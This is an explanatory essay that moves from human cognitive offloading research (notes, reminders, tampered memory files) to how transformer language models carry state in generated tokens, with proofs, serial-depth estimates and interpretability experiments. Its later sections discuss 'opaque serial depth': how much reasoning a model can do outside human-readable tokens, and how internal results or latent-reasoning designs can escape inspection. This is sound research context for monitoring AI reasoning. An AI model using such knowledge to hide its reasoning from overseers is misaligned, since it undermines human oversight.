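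Drawing can also add information. Someone who draws a right-angled triangle has to decide whether to make it tall or flat, which a sentence about right-angled triangles leaves open. Zhang and Patel count this as a benefit of external representations, since a specific case is often easier to think about. But the added detail can mislead. If the two short sides happen to be equal, the line from the right angle to the middle of the longest side meets that side at a right angle. Someone who relies on the drawing might think this is true of all right-angled triangles, when it is true only of those with equal short sides.

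Looking is not always easier than remembering. Kirsh points out that people may have to search a cluttered scene for what they want and then make sense of it. Moving the pieces of a puzzle also destroys the previous arrangement, unless someone has recorded it.

### Solving the puzzle without seeing it

External representations do not always improve every measure of problem solving. Noyes and Garland (2003), in *Solving the Tower of Hanoi*, compared people who solved the puzzle mentally with people who used a computer or a physical model. The mental solvers were the most efficient, but they took longer and were more likely to fail.

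Fansher, Shah and Hélie (2022), in *The effect of mode of presentation on Tower of Hanoi problem solving*, studied this in two larger experiments, with 129 students and 371 young adults online. Everyone had 15 minutes to try a four-disk puzzle, which takes at least 15 moves, and then another 15 minutes to try a five-disk puzzle, which takes at least 31. Some people saw the disks move on a screen. Others saw only a static picture and had to imagine where the disks were, although they could ask for a brief look at the current position.

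On the five-disk puzzle, 93% of students who could see the disks finished in time, compared with 63% of those who had to imagine them. In the online experiment, the figures were 87% and 55%. But among people who finished, those who had imagined the disks used fewer moves in both experiments, with an estimated difference of about 14 moves. With four disks, the number of moves did not differ reliably.

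Mental solvers also waited much longer between moves. In the online experiment, they took 14 seconds per move on the five-disk puzzle, while people who could see the disks took about five seconds. The students who worked mentally said they relied more on remembering sequences of moves. Students who tried both ways reported more trial and error when they could see the disks.

Fansher and colleagues think that people try things out when a move takes almost no effort. People who can see the disks can make a move, look at the result and try something else. If they have to imagine the disks, they risk losing track with each move, so it is better to think first.

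The comparison of moves leaves out everyone who ran out of time. If weaker solvers ran out of time mainly in the mental group, the rest of that group would look better even if working mentally had no benefit. Fansher and colleagues reply that most of those who didn't finish had made around the minimum number of moves or fewer, so they weren't moving disks at random. But this doesn't show how many moves they would have needed to finish. The longer pauses are more convincing evidence because that comparison includes people who didn't finish.

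Speaking might also have helped the mental solvers. Noyes and Garland thought that talking through the solution explained part of their result, and mental solvers in Fansher and colleagues' first experiment had to call out their moves. In the online experiment, mental solvers typed their moves instead, and those who finished still needed fewer moves. However, they looked at the current position 13 to 16 times on average during the second puzzle, so they weren't working entirely in their heads.

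Weaker evidence suggests that people learned something from working mentally. In the online experiment, 79% of those who had done the first puzzle mentally finished the second, compared with 65% of those who had seen the disks while doing the first. This difference was only just significant and did not appear in the student experiment.

These results are compatible with Zhang and Norman's. In their experiments, students could see the objects in every version of the puzzle, and they made fewer moves when the rules were built into the objects. Fansher and colleagues kept the rules the same and hid the state of the puzzle. Seeing the state helps people finish the puzzle, but may make them less careful along the way. Both sets of results support Zhang and Norman's view that external representations change the task itself, but the newer results count against the idea that seeing more of the problem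 always helps.

### Telling storage from a change of form

Researchers can test whether form matters by showing people the same information throughout a task and changing only its form. If people do better with one version, it can't be because that version stored more information.

A simple game illustrates this. Two players take turns choosing numbers from 1 to 9, and nobody can choose a number twice. The first to hold three numbers that add up to 15 wins. The players write down their choices, so they don't have to remember them. Now put the numbers in a square:

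| | | |
|:---:|:---:|:---:|
| 2 | 7 | 6 |
| 9 | 5 | 1 |
| 4 | 3 | 8 |

In one game, two players take turns choosing numbers from 1 to 9, and the first to hold three that add up to 15 wins. Arranging the numbers in a 3-by-3 magic square turns the game into tic-tac-toe, because every row, column and diagonal adds up to 15 and no other set of three different numbers does. A player whose opponent holds 2 and 5 can then see that 8 is the danger, without adding, because it completes the line. Zhang (1993), in *The Interaction between Perceptual and Cognitive Processes in a Distributed Problem Solving*, compared tic-tac-toe with other games of the same structure. People's strategies varied with the form of the game and affected how they played much more than planning did.

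Researchers can test for storage by keeping the form of a problem the same and taking the information away, as Furst and Hitch did when they made numbers disappear after four seconds. An experiment could test both storage and form by having people multiply in Arabic or Roman numerals, with the problem either staying on the page or disappearing. How much worse people did when the problem disappeared would show how much they relied on the page for storage. Any difference between the numerals when the problem stayed visible would be due to form, or to people having had more practice with one of them.

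A better form can also reduce how much people have to remember. Someone working from a list of statements about pulleys has to remember the pull in one rope while looking for the statement about the next. One could test how much of a diagram's advantage comes from this by letting people add each result to the list as they find it. The problem solver in Larkin and Simon's analysis already adds its results to the list, and it still has to look at 138 items.

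## Choosing to write things down, and relying on the notes

In the experiments on arithmetic and puzzles, researchers mostly decided what people could see or write, but in everyday life people choose for themselves. Someone who has just worked out that 47 × 6 is 282 can write the figure down or try to remember it. Writing it down takes a moment, and so does finding it later. Remembering it takes attention that the person needs for the next multiplication, and they may still forget it.

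Suppose that having the figure when it is needed is worth $v$. The person will still have it with probability $p$ if they rely on memory and $q$ if they rely on paper. Remembering costs an effort $m$, while writing and looking up cost $w$. Writing the figure down is the better choice if

$$(q - p)\,v > w - m$$

The person needs the carried 4 again almost at once, so $p$ is almost as high as $q$, and writing the 4 down gains little. They have to keep the 282 for much longer, so it makes sense to write it down.

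Risko and Gilbert (2016), in *Cognitive Offloading*, reviewed research on what leads people to offload and how offloading affects their thinking. They argue that people decide based on how well they think they would manage unaided. The choice therefore depends on their estimate of $p$, which may be wrong. According to *From metacognitive beliefs to strategy selection*, it also depends on their estimate of $q$, since people offload less to a device that they expect to be unreliable.

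### Notes in a long calculation

Cary and Carlson (2001), in *Distributing Working Memory Resources during Problem Solving*, let people take notes while they did multi-step arithmetic. People wrote down most of their interim results, but fewer when taking notes required more effort. They also wrote down fewer when the task had the same goal structure each time, perhaps because they knew when they would need each figure.

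Effort matters in other tasks too. *Influence of the physical effort of reminder-setting on strategic offloading* (Chiu and Gilbert, 2023) found that people set fewer reminders when each one took more physical effort, however much they had to remember. *Consequences of cognitive offloading* (Grinschgl, Papenmeier and Meyerhoff, 2021) tested 172 people on a pattern-copying task. *The role of short-term memory, type of practice and metacognitive judgments* explains that people in this task must open a window each time they want to see the original, so they can either keep looking or try to remember more of it. When offloading was harder, people did less of it and copied less well, but they remembered the material better in a surprise test.

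Many of the notes in Cary and Carlson's experiment had labels, such as "C = 10". People used fewer labels when their notes appeared in a consistent arrangement than when the locations varied. With practice, people whose goals always had the same structure also labelled fewer of their notes. Cary and Carlson conclude that people have both explicit and implicit ways of keeping track of which result is which. A written "C" identifies a result explicitly, but a fixed place on the page can also identify it without a label.

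A stored value is useful only if the person can tell what it is a value of. Suppose the next step is to calculate B − C, and the page contains an unlabelled 14 and 10. If B is 14, the answer is 4, but if B is 10, it is −4. With three unlabelled results, there are six ways to match them to three names, and the person has to remember which is right, so part of the state is still in their head. In column multiplication, the row and column of each digit show what it stands for.

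Labels might help in other ways, such as by making people think about what they have just worked out. If so, people would have less reason to drop the labels when the notes had fixed places.

Paper can also affect how people do a calculation. In *External Support and the Development of Problem-Solving Routines*, Cary and Carlson had people practise complex arithmetic problems with or without pencil and paper. Those with paper took longer to settle on a routine, but their routines more often followed the conceptual structure of the task. A worked example strongly influenced how people started but did not override the effect of paper. That effect may be because people without paper prefer an order that lets them use each result straight away, so they have less to remember.

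### Judging one's own memory

*Outsourcing Memory to External Tools* (Gilbert, Boldt and colleagues, 2022) describes a computer task for studying how people choose between memory and reminders. People drag ten numbered circles, in order, to the bottom of a box. Before they start, they learn that one circle, such as the 3, has to go to the top instead. They can remember this, or immediately drag the 3 close to the top edge, where its position will remind them when its turn comes.

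People set more reminders when they had three such exceptions to remember instead of one, and when arithmetic questions kept interrupting them. Without reminders, they made more mistakes in these conditions, so it made sense to set more, though they did not necessarily set the ideal number.

A later version of the task uses points to test whether people choose reminders as often as they should. Someone who remembers 55% of the exceptions and earns 10 points for each one remembered will average 5.5 points per exception. If reminders always work, this person should use them when they earn 6 points per exception, but rely on memory when they earn only 5. The researchers calculated each person's best choice from their own accuracy and found that people generally used reminders too often.

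One reason is that people tend to underestimate their memory. In one experiment, people's confidence was almost unrelated to how well they remembered (a correlation of −0.01), but it still predicted how many reminders they set. In another, researchers varied the difficulty of practice trials and described the same performance in encouraging or critical terms. This changed people's confidence but not their accuracy, and those who became more confident relied less on reminders. This is stronger evidence than a correlation because the researchers changed the confidence themselves.

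Yet one group in that experiment became overconfident and still used too many reminders, which low confidence can't explain. Gilbert and colleagues think people also want to avoid mental effort, since the bias became smaller, though it didn't disappear, when people earned money for doing well. This part of the preference may not be a mistake, because the points don't measure effort, and someone could reasonably give up half a point to avoid the strain of remembering.

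Habit also affects whether people use reminders. People who had to use either reminders or memory in the first half of an experiment tended to stick with that method when they were free to choose. People can also judge their memory correctly and not act on it. Children under nine knew that they were more likely to forget three things than one, but they set reminders equally often in both cases.

Other studies found weaker evidence that confidence affects offloading. Richmond, Burnett and colleagues, in *Individual Differences in Prospective and Retrospective Memory Offloading*, tested 208 students on the circles task and on remembering strings of letters. Students who underestimated their memory did not offload more often in either task. However, the researchers had calculated that they needed 284 people, so they could have missed a weak relationship. *Individual differences in cognitive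 offloading* mentions an experiment in which fake feedback lowered people's confidence in the pattern-copying task. People then thought they had offloaded more, but they hadn't. Perhaps looking at a pattern again is so easy that people do it without considering how good their memory is.

### Losing the notes

People who write something down may stop trying to remember it. Kelly and Risko (2019), in *Offloading memory*, tested this in two experiments with 64 students each. The students heard lists of 20 words, one word every four seconds, and wrote down each word. They could look at their notes when recalling the first three lists, but not the fourth. Half of them knew this before hearing the fourth list, and the other half found out only afterwards.

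Students who expected to be able to use their notes recalled 36% of the words in the first experiment and 35% in the second, while those who knew they would have to rely on memory recalled 49% and 51%. Everyone wrote the words down, so the difference came from what they expected.

The loss was greatest at the start of the list. In the first experiment, students recalled 42% of the first two words if they expected to have their notes, and 77% if they didn't. Those who expected their notes did no worse than the others on the last two words, and did better in the combined data from both experiments. Rehearsal usually favours the first words of a list, so these students had probably rehearsed less. That would fit Souza and Oberauer's finding that rehearsal helps people remember which words were in a list.

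People who rely on notes also seem to remember less about how the notes are organised. Magen and Tomer-Offen (2025), in *Reduced relational and item-specific processing in cognitive offloading*, gave people a list of 48 words from eight categories in random order, in two experiments with 40 people each. Those who unexpectedly lost their typed lists recalled fewer words than those who had known they would lose them, by an average of more than twice the usual spread of scores within a group. The surprised group remembered words from fewer categories and were less likely to recall words from the same category together. In the first experiment, they recognised 68% of the words, compared with 85% for the other group, and mistook 20% of new words for words on the list, compared with 11%.

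Two earlier studies found that people who offload a list still remember its general theme. Magen and Tomer-Offen point out that those lists had only 10 to 15 words, all on one theme, so the theme would be hard to miss. People with longer, more varied notes may not remember how the notes are arranged, and so may need labels on the page.

In *Let it go*, Dupre and Ball (2026) studied what people think about while they wait to use a reminder. They asked 320 students to press a key when a certain word, such as "dune", appeared during another task, and then to type the word paired with it, such as "manor". In the first session, students who expected reminders always received them. Before the second, they promised some students reminders, told others there was a 50% chance of getting them, and offered a third group none. They then withheld the reminders from about half of the students who were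 hoping for them.

Students who felt sure of getting reminders thought about the words much less. When asked what was on their minds, they mentioned the words about 15% of the time, compared with about 40% for students without reminders. If the reminders then failed to appear, they responded correctly to only 15% of the words, while students who had never expected reminders got 29% right. Dupre and Ball treat this difference in accuracy as suggestive, because the statistical evidence for it was modest. Some of it could also come from the surprise of not finding a reminder, or from having planned to rely on one. Students who had expected a 50% chance of reminders got 21% right, which did not differ reliably from either group's score.

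Dupre and Ball distinguish between *duplicative* offloading, in which people also keep a copy in their heads, and *substitutive* offloading, in which they rely on the external copy alone. Substitution is risky, but in their experiment the risk was small compared with the benefit. Students got 76% right when promised reminders appeared and 15% right when they didn't. If students always trusted a reminder fully but it appeared only a fraction $r$ of the time, they would get $0.76r + 0.15(1 - r)$ right on average. Students without reminders got about 27% right, so trusting the reminder would improve scores as long as it appeared more than about one time in five.

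Not keeping a copy in memory can also help people remember other things. Richmond and colleagues describe an experiment by Storm and Stone in which people studied one list of words, either saved it on a computer or didn't, and then studied a second list. They remembered more of the second list when they had saved the first. In a follow-up, this happened only when people could rely on the computer to save the list.

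Gilbert and colleagues think fears about the harm from digital memory aids are overstated. In one of their experiments, people forgot roughly 45% of what they had to do when they relied on memory, and only about 5% when they used reminders. Someone who avoids reminders to exercise their memory gives up that benefit.

### Accepting what the notes contain

People who rely on notes still have to decide whether to believe them. Risko, Kelly and colleagues (2019) studied this in *Offloading Memory Leaves Us Vulnerable to Memory Manipulation*. Students heard lists of words and typed them into a file. After each list, the screen went dark for 30 seconds while they counted backwards in sevens, and then they could use the file to recall the words. The file stayed the same for the first three lists, but on the fourth a researcher secretly added a word while the screen was dark.

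In the first experiment, all 72 students copied the inserted word onto their answer sheets. Nineteen of them wrote next to it that they had 0% confidence in it, so copying the word doesn't prove that they believed it had been on the original list. Even so, most students mentioned nothing unusual afterwards. When the researchers said that they might have added a word and asked which one it was, 53% of students identified it if it was at the top of the list, but only 28% if it was in the middle.

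In another experiment, 120 students judged each word separately while the file was still in view. They accepted the inserted word 78% of the time, compared with 98% for words they had really heard, so they were somewhat sensitive to the change. When the inserted word was in the middle of the list, students who accepted it also took longer than students judging a real word in the same position.

In two of the experiments, students then took a surprise test without the file. The table shows how often they said that a word had been on the final list:

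| Type of word | Experiment with 40 students | Experiment with 120 students |
|---|---:|---:|
| Heard on the final list | 66% | 70% |
| Inserted into the file | 60% | 45–50% |
| Heard on the third list | 40% | 35% |
| Heard on the first list | 16% | 18% |
| New | 2.5% | 4% |

At least about half of the students therefore remembered the inserted word as genuine. But they had seen it in their own file shortly before, so some may have remembered the word correctly and been wrong only about where it came from. They often made the same mistake with words from the third list. The difference in how often they made it with those words and with the inserted word was no longer significant in either experiment once the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons.

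Accepting the word may have been reasonable. In the smaller experiment, students without the file failed to recognise about a third of the words they had typed, or about seven in a list of 20. Someone who expects to forget that many will also expect to find unfamiliar words in an unaltered file, and forgetting is a far more likely explanation than a researcher secretly editing the list.

*Reducing the Perceived Reliability of an External Memory Store Reduces Susceptibility* (Pereira, Kelly and colleagues, 2022) found that people accepted changes to an external memory store less readily when they had reason to doubt it. *Susceptibility to External Memory Store Manipulation* (Pereira, 2021) reports that it can also help to tell people about an earlier change, or to warn them that they will lose access to the store later. The warning about losing access isn't about tampering, but it presumably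 makes people memorise more of the list, which gives them something to compare the file with.

### What makes notes reliable

A note has to be available when its user needs it. A person who can't find a note notices at once and can try to remember the figure it held or work it out again. Other faults are harder to notice, because the page may look the same as it would if nothing were wrong.

The note must also have the right label, or a position that shows what it refers to. How much a mix-up matters depends on the next step. Someone who confuses the two partial products in 47 × 36 will still get 1692, because 282 and 1410 can be added in either order, but confusing two figures before a subtraction or division will usually give the wrong answer.

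Notes need to be up to date as well. Someone adding 23, 48 and 16 might write down 23, then 71, then 87. If the earlier totals stay on the page, the person has to know which one is current. People can cross out old totals or always use the lowest figure in a column. A language model can have the same problem when an old value remains in its text. In the circles task, reminders can't become outdated because each circle leaves the screen once the person has dealt with it.

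Finally, a person can rely on notes only if nobody has altered them without that person's knowledge. Alterations are easier to check for in arithmetic than in a list of unrelated words, because a person can test a figure against the original problem. But quick checks can fail. Suppose somebody changes 965 × 3 = 2,895 to 2,985. Both figures are slightly below 3,000 and end in 5, so a rough estimate and a look at the last digit would miss the change. Adding up the digits, an old way of checking multiplication, would miss it too, because swapping two digits leaves their sum the same. To find the error, the person would have to multiply 965 by 3 again, which is the work they wrote the note to avoid.

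## How generated tokens carry state in a transformer

A person who loses a note may still remember what was written on it. Whether a language model has anything similar depends on what is left after each forward pass. Nearly all current language models are *transformers*, neural networks in which every token passes through the same stack of layers.

### Layers and attention

A transformer first turns each token into a *vector*, a list of perhaps several thousand numbers that also reflects the token's position in the text. Each layer then updates all the vectors in two stages. First, *attention* brings information from other positions into each vector. It is the only step that mixes information between tokens (*KV Cache Compression Through the Lens of Transform Coding*, 2026). Then a *feed-forward network* processes each vector separately.

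For attention, the layer calculates three new vectors at each position: a *query*, a *key* and a *value*. It compares the query at position $i$ with the keys at that position and all earlier ones, and turns the matches into weights that add up to one. The result is a weighted average of the values:

$$a_i = \sum_{j \le i} w_{ij}\, v_j, \qquad w_{ij} = \frac{e^{q_i \cdot k_j}}{\sum_{m \le i} e^{q_i \cdot k_m}}$$

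Suppose a model adding 29 and 57 has written a carried 1 and now must produce the tens digit. If the query at the current position closely matches the key of the written 1, the average will consist mostly of that token's value. These matches develop during training. Most layers have several attention *heads*, each with its own queries, keys and values, so one layer can fetch several pieces of information at once.

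A position never receives information from later positions, and each layer uses only the output of the layer below. After the last layer, the model uses the vector at the final position to assign a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the software picks one of those tokens.

A model with 60 layers uses exactly 60 whether the question is easy or hard. A longer text requires more calculation, but the positions go through each layer in parallel, so the number of layers stays the same.

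### The recursion

Levy and colleagues describe the whole process with one formula:

$$S_{k+1} = S_k \oplus M(S_k)$$

$S_0$ is the user's input, $M$ is the model, and ⊕ means appending the new token. If $S_0$ is the problem 29 + 57, the model might write the units digit, then the carry, then the tens digit. $S_1$ is then the problem followed by 6, $S_2$ also includes the carried 1, and $S_3$ also includes the 8.

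$M$ is the same function on every pass. The software often picks tokens partly at random, so Levy and colleagues count the random seed as part of the input. With the same text and seed, the model always produces the same next token, whatever happened in earlier passes. Anything one pass needs from an earlier pass must therefore be in the text or follow from it.

The state consists of the tokens, not the words on the screen. In *Localising Errors in Language Model Inference*, Boman (2026) distinguishes the token history, which later passes use, from the characters that the software displays.

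A token holds very little information compared with the pass that produces it, so it can't carry everything the pass has computed. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) analyses one model design with a vocabulary of 151,936 tokens and vectors of 2,048 numbers. One token from that vocabulary conveys at most about 17 bits of information, while a single vector takes up 32,768 bits if each number is stored in 16 bits.

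### The key-value cache

Taken literally, the recursion wastes a lot of computation. To add token 1,001, the model would have to run the first 1,000 tokens through every layer again. The results would be the same as before because, as *Lexico* (2024) explains, the keys and values of earlier tokens don't depend on later ones. The software therefore saves these keys and values in a *key-value cache*. At each step, it processes only the newest token, compares that token's query with the saved keys, and adds the new key and value to the cache. It doesn't save old queries because no later position uses them.

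The cache contains nothing that the model couldn't recompute from the tokens, so it saves time without adding information. *The Residual Stream Is All You Need* (2026) reports that removing the cache and recalculating everything produced identical tokens. Using a cache is therefore consistent with the claim that only tokens carry information from one pass to the next.

The vector for a written word can include results the model has computed by that point and that a reader couldn't infer from the word alone. The model uses these internal results at later positions, and it would use the same results if it recalculated them.

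Shan, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations*, found evidence of this in a counting task. They scattered short records about cities through a long text and asked models how many records there were. When the models reasoned first, they usually listed them one by one. The researchers used unnumbered lists, so the text never stated the count so far. They then replaced the internal results for one listed item with those from the end of the next item.

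If the model had just listed its third record, for example, it now had the internal results for the fourth. The text was unchanged, so the next item should still have been the fourth record. But Qwen3-8B skipped to the fifth in 24 of 30 trials, and Gemma-4-E4B did so in 21 of 30. When the researchers put back an item's own internal results, Qwen never skipped a record and Gemma skipped one in two trials. After a skip, the models almost always continued with the record after the one they had skipped to.

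Shan and colleagues interpret this as an internal counter that the models update as they go. But the internal results they moved also contained information about the record, so the model may have gone on to whatever came after the record it now seemed to have listed, without counting. Either way, later passes used internal results that no longer matched the visible words.

The final count also depended on these results. When the researchers wiped the internal results for the written list, accuracy fell from 97% to 1% for Qwen and from 70% to 15% for Gemma. Wiping the results for the original records made no difference, presumably because the list already held what the models needed.

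The tokens are enough to continue the process, as Levy and colleagues say, but only together with the model, which reconstructs a great deal from them. Someone reading the text may not be able to tell what the model reconstructs.

### The way back to the first layer

The cache allows only a limited number of calculation steps in sequence, because information can move to a later position or a higher layer but never to a lower layer. For example, a key saved at layer 10 is available only to layer 10 at later positions, and the result goes on to layer 11.

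Suppose a model has three layers and a problem takes four steps, each of which needs the previous step's result and uses one layer. After three steps, the result is at the top layer, so no layer is left for the fourth step, and the model can use the result only to choose the next token. If that token records the result, the result enters the first layer at the next position, where three more layers can process it. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes this as resetting the depth of the result to zero.

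Results from lower layers can reach later positions without becoming tokens. For instance, the second layer can use what the first layer computed at an earlier position. But each transfer takes a layer, so the chain of steps between one written result and the next can't be longer than the number of layers, however long the text is.

Baherwani and colleagues ran experiments in which they gave models fixed filler tokens. Filler adds positions where the model can calculate in parallel, but it can't return a result to the first layer, because the tokens are the same whatever the model calculates. Any benefit must therefore come from something other than a longer chain of dependent steps.

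### A running parity

The *parity* of a list of 0s and 1s is 0 if the number of 1s is even and 1 if it is odd. A model can work out the parity of 1, 0, 1, 1, 0 by writing down the parity so far after each input, starting from 0:

| Step | Next input | Old parity | New parity, written as a token |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

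The model writes 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, and the last 1 is the answer. At the fourth step, it needs only the written 0 and the next input. Without the 0, it would have to use the first three inputs again. Working out each of the five parities from the beginning would take 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 = 15 inputs, compared with five using the written values. For a list of 1,000, it would take 500,500 inputs instead of 1,000.

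The original list stays in the text, so the parities don't have to record the problem. They are intermediate results, like the partial products in a written multiplication.

If the model writes a running parity of 0 after three inputs, those inputs could have been 0, 0, 0; 0, 1, 1; 1, 0, 1; or 1, 1, 0. The rest of the calculation is the same in all four cases. The model still needs to know which input comes next, and it can work this out from the number of parities it has written, but not from the latest parity alone.

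Cabannes, Arnal and colleagues (2024), in *Iteration Head*, give the general form of such tasks:

$$s_t = F(s_{t-1}, x_t)$$

The new state $s_t = F(s_{t-1}, x_t)$ depends only on the old state $s_{t-1}$ and the next input $x_t$. For parity, $F$ adds the two and takes the remainder after division by 2. In school addition, the old state is the carry and the next input is a column of digits. In longer tasks, the last token often holds only part of the state. Someone working out 47 × 36 needs both partial products, 282 and 1410, at the end, and a model would have to fetch the first from further back in the text.

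A transformer can also find the parity of a short list without writing intermediate results. Attention can average the inputs, and if the model knows the list's length, it can get the number of 1s from the average. Cabannes and colleagues trained small two-layer models on lists of up to 32 inputs. When the vectors had only 32 numbers, models that answered directly did better than models that wrote the running parity. Picking out the right input at each step seems to have been harder for such small models than counting up to 32. Counting gets harder for longer lists because the averages get closer together. With 1,000 inputs, the averages for 500 and 501 ones differ by 0.001.

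### What transformers can solve with and without written steps

Two sets of proofs show what written steps add in principle. They concern which problems a transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve as the input length, $n$, grows without limit. "Can solve" means that some set of weights gives the right answer every time, though training may not find them.

Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, let the precision of the model's arithmetic grow slowly, in proportion to the logarithm of $n$. Their results depend on how many tokens the model may write before answering:

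| Tokens before the answer | Problems the transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰, which circuits of fixed depth can solve |
| In proportion to log *n* | At most those that a computer can solve with very little memory (the class L) |
| In proportion to *n* | Everything that a machine with a fixed number of states can do in one pass through the input, and possibly more |
| Any fixed power of *n* | Exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time (the class P) |

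The result for no tokens comes from Merrill and Sabharwal's earlier work. The third row includes every task of the form $s_t = F(s_{t-1}, x_t)$ with a fixed set of possible states and inputs. They knew of no particular problem for which a logarithmic number of tokens would help, so very short reasoning may add little for long inputs.

The proof of what transformers can do constructs a transformer that imitates a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, by writing one token for each of the machine's steps. It assumes that attention divides its weight equally among the best matches and gives none to the rest, that each position can use earlier positions but not itself, and that the model has a slightly more flexible way of rescaling its vectors than usual. The limits on what transformers can do hold without these assumptions. But the conclusion that writing tokens makes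 transformers more powerful relies on conjectures that most experts believe but nobody has proved, such as that the complexity class TC⁰ is smaller than the class NC¹.

Li and colleagues keep the precision constant, which is closer to real models with 16- or 32-bit numbers. Without written steps, or with only a logarithmic number of them, such a transformer can solve only problems in AC⁰, a smaller class than TC⁰. Parity isn't in AC⁰, so these transformers must fail at it once the lists are long enough. A transformer with the growing precision that Merrill and Sabharwal assume can solve parity without written steps. *Opening the Black Box* (Pan, Liang and colleagues, 2026) leaves out the condition of constant precision when it lists parity among the problems that a transformer of constant depth can't solve.

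Li and colleagues prove that a transformer with $T$ written steps can solve any problem that a logic circuit with $T$ gates can solve. Suppose a circuit checks whether the first input is 0 and the second is 1. The model first writes the opposite of the first input. In the next pass, it reads that token and the second input, and writes 1 if both are 1. Each token holds the output of one gate, so later gates can use it. The proof builds the circuit's layout into the model's information about positions. It also assumes that the vectors grow slowly with the input length $n$ and that each length can have a different model, neither of which is true of real models.

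Shuffling five objects is a better example than parity of a task that seems to need written steps. The task is to decide whether a long list of shuffles returns the objects to their original order. Counting the shuffles isn't enough, because their order matters. Li and colleagues show that a transformer can solve the task if it writes a number of tokens proportional to the length of the list. If TC⁰ is smaller than NC¹, a transformer with a fixed number of layers can't solve it for lists of every length without writing intermediate tokens, at least in their version with fixed-point arithmetic.

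They also trained small transformers on a related task, giving the final arrangement of the objects as numbers from 1 to 5. Only models that used written arrangements did it well. Those without them were usually right about 20% of the time, no better than guessing. To check whether the arrangements helped only by giving the models more to learn from in training, the researchers trained other models to predict the same running arrangements without feeding the predictions back as input. These models still failed. When testing the successful models, the researchers supplied the correct arrangements so far and checked whether the model predicted every next one, so the models didn't have to recover from their own mistakes.

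This makes it harder to treat storage and extra steps as competing explanations. Another forward pass lengthens a chain of reasoning only if it can use the result of the previous one, and in a standard transformer that result has to be in a token. Filler tokens provide extra passes without storing results this way, but a model can't store a new result in its text without taking an extra step.

### Serial depth in actual models

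The proofs apply to inputs of unlimited length, while real models have a particular size. Brown-Cohen and colleagues estimated how much *serial* computation a real model can do between tokens, meaning computation in which each step has to wait for the one before. They count basic operations on at most two numbers, such as an addition. Adding eight numbers takes seven additions but has a depth of three, because the numbers can be added in pairs over three rounds. *Opaque serial depth* is the length of the longest chain of dependent operations that doesn't pass through something people can interpret. For an ordinary transformer, they treat the tokens as interpretable.

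For Google's Gemma 3 models, the limit ranged from 4,490 operations for the smallest to 11,662 for the largest. The figure for the largest model comes from the formula

$$11{,}322 + 20\log_2 T$$

where $T$ is the number of tokens in the text. Doubling the length of the text adds only 20 operations.

These are upper limits on the number of very small operations in sequence, and one attention step takes many of them, so a depth of 11,662 doesn't mean that the model can take 11,662 steps of reasoning. But the formula shows that depth grows slowly if the model is only given more text. If the model instead writes 1,000 tokens that each build on the last, the whole chain of operations can be up to about 1,000 times as long.

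Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, use a somewhat different count, which they approximate for standard transformers as

$$L\,(4\lceil\log_2 d\rceil + \lceil\log_2 S\rceil + 17)$$

where $L$ is the number of layers, $d$ the length of the vectors and $S$ the length of the text, and the brackets mean rounding up. A model with 60 layers, vectors of 4,096 numbers and a text of 131,072 tokens would have a depth of 60 × (48 + 17 + 17) = 4,920. They found no open-source model with written reasoning above 17,000, and depth has grown slowly in recent years. Developers have mostly gained serial computation by having models write more.

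Other designs don't have this limit. In COCONUT, the model feeds its last internal vector back into the first layer instead of choosing a token. If the 60-layer model did this 1,000 times, its depth without written tokens would be about 4.9 million. A *looped transformer* runs the same layers several times before producing a token, so its depth grows with the number of loops. Brown-Cohen and colleagues add that a model has no fixed limit if it can keep writing internal vectors to a lasting memory and reading them back.

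It isn't always clear which kind of design a company uses. Sheffield and colleagues mention reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra may be a looped transformer. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has said that the depth of the company's current frontier models, including Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. If so, even a looped Astra would have to write tokens for very long chains of dependent steps.

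Cabannes and colleagues consider it a shortcoming that transformers must put their state into tokens, and think an internal state would make more sense for complex tasks. Brown-Cohen and colleagues would rather keep the limit, because it forces models to do long reasoning in a form that people can inspect. But the counting experiment shows that people may not see all the information that later passes use from those tokens.

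### Iteration heads

To continue a running parity, a model has to find the next input and combine it with the previous parity. Cabannes and colleagues worked out how a two-layer transformer could do this, then found the same arrangement in small models they had trained. They called it an *iteration head*.

Suppose the inputs 1, 0, 1, 1, 0 are at positions 1 to 5, with an end-of-input marker at position 6. The model has written the parities 1, 1, 0 at positions 7 to 9 and now has to produce the fourth. In the first layer, attention locates the marker. The feed-forward network then calculates which input comes next from the marker's position and the current position, since 9 − 6 + 1 = 4. In the second layer, attention retrieves the fourth input, which is 1. The last parity, 0, doesn't need to be retrieved because it is the token at the current position. The second feed-forward network combines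 the 0 and the 1, and the model writes 1.

Pan and colleagues describe iteration heads as attending to the tokens the model has already generated. Cabannes and colleagues found an arrangement in which attention fetches the next input, while the last written state passes through the layers as part of the current vector.

When the researchers blocked either attention pattern, the models did little better than chance. When they removed all other attention, accuracy stayed perfect. A model trained to copy lists also reached 100% accuracy on parity after they retrained only its second feed-forward network. Attention had evidently learned to find the next input whatever the task, while the feed-forward network computed $F$. But iteration heads aren't the only solution, since a single-layer model also learned to write correct parities.

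Zhang, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Finite State Automata Inside Transformers with Chain-of-Thought*, studied larger models on tasks with 60 possible states. The late feed-forward networks did most of the state updating. In the last one, the researchers could match 90% of the units to a particular new state. Replacing the output of individual attention heads had little effect. Only attention moves information between positions, so it must still have brought in the next input, perhaps through many heads.

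Shan and colleagues found something similar to the fetching step in the large general-purpose models Qwen and Gemma. Just before either model wrote the next item in its list, certain attention heads put most of their weight on the next record in the original text. Switching off these heads increased how often the model failed to write the correct next item, by 60 percentage points for Qwen and 80 for Gemma. Switching off the same number of randomly chosen heads increased failures by 10 and 6.7 percentage points, respectively.

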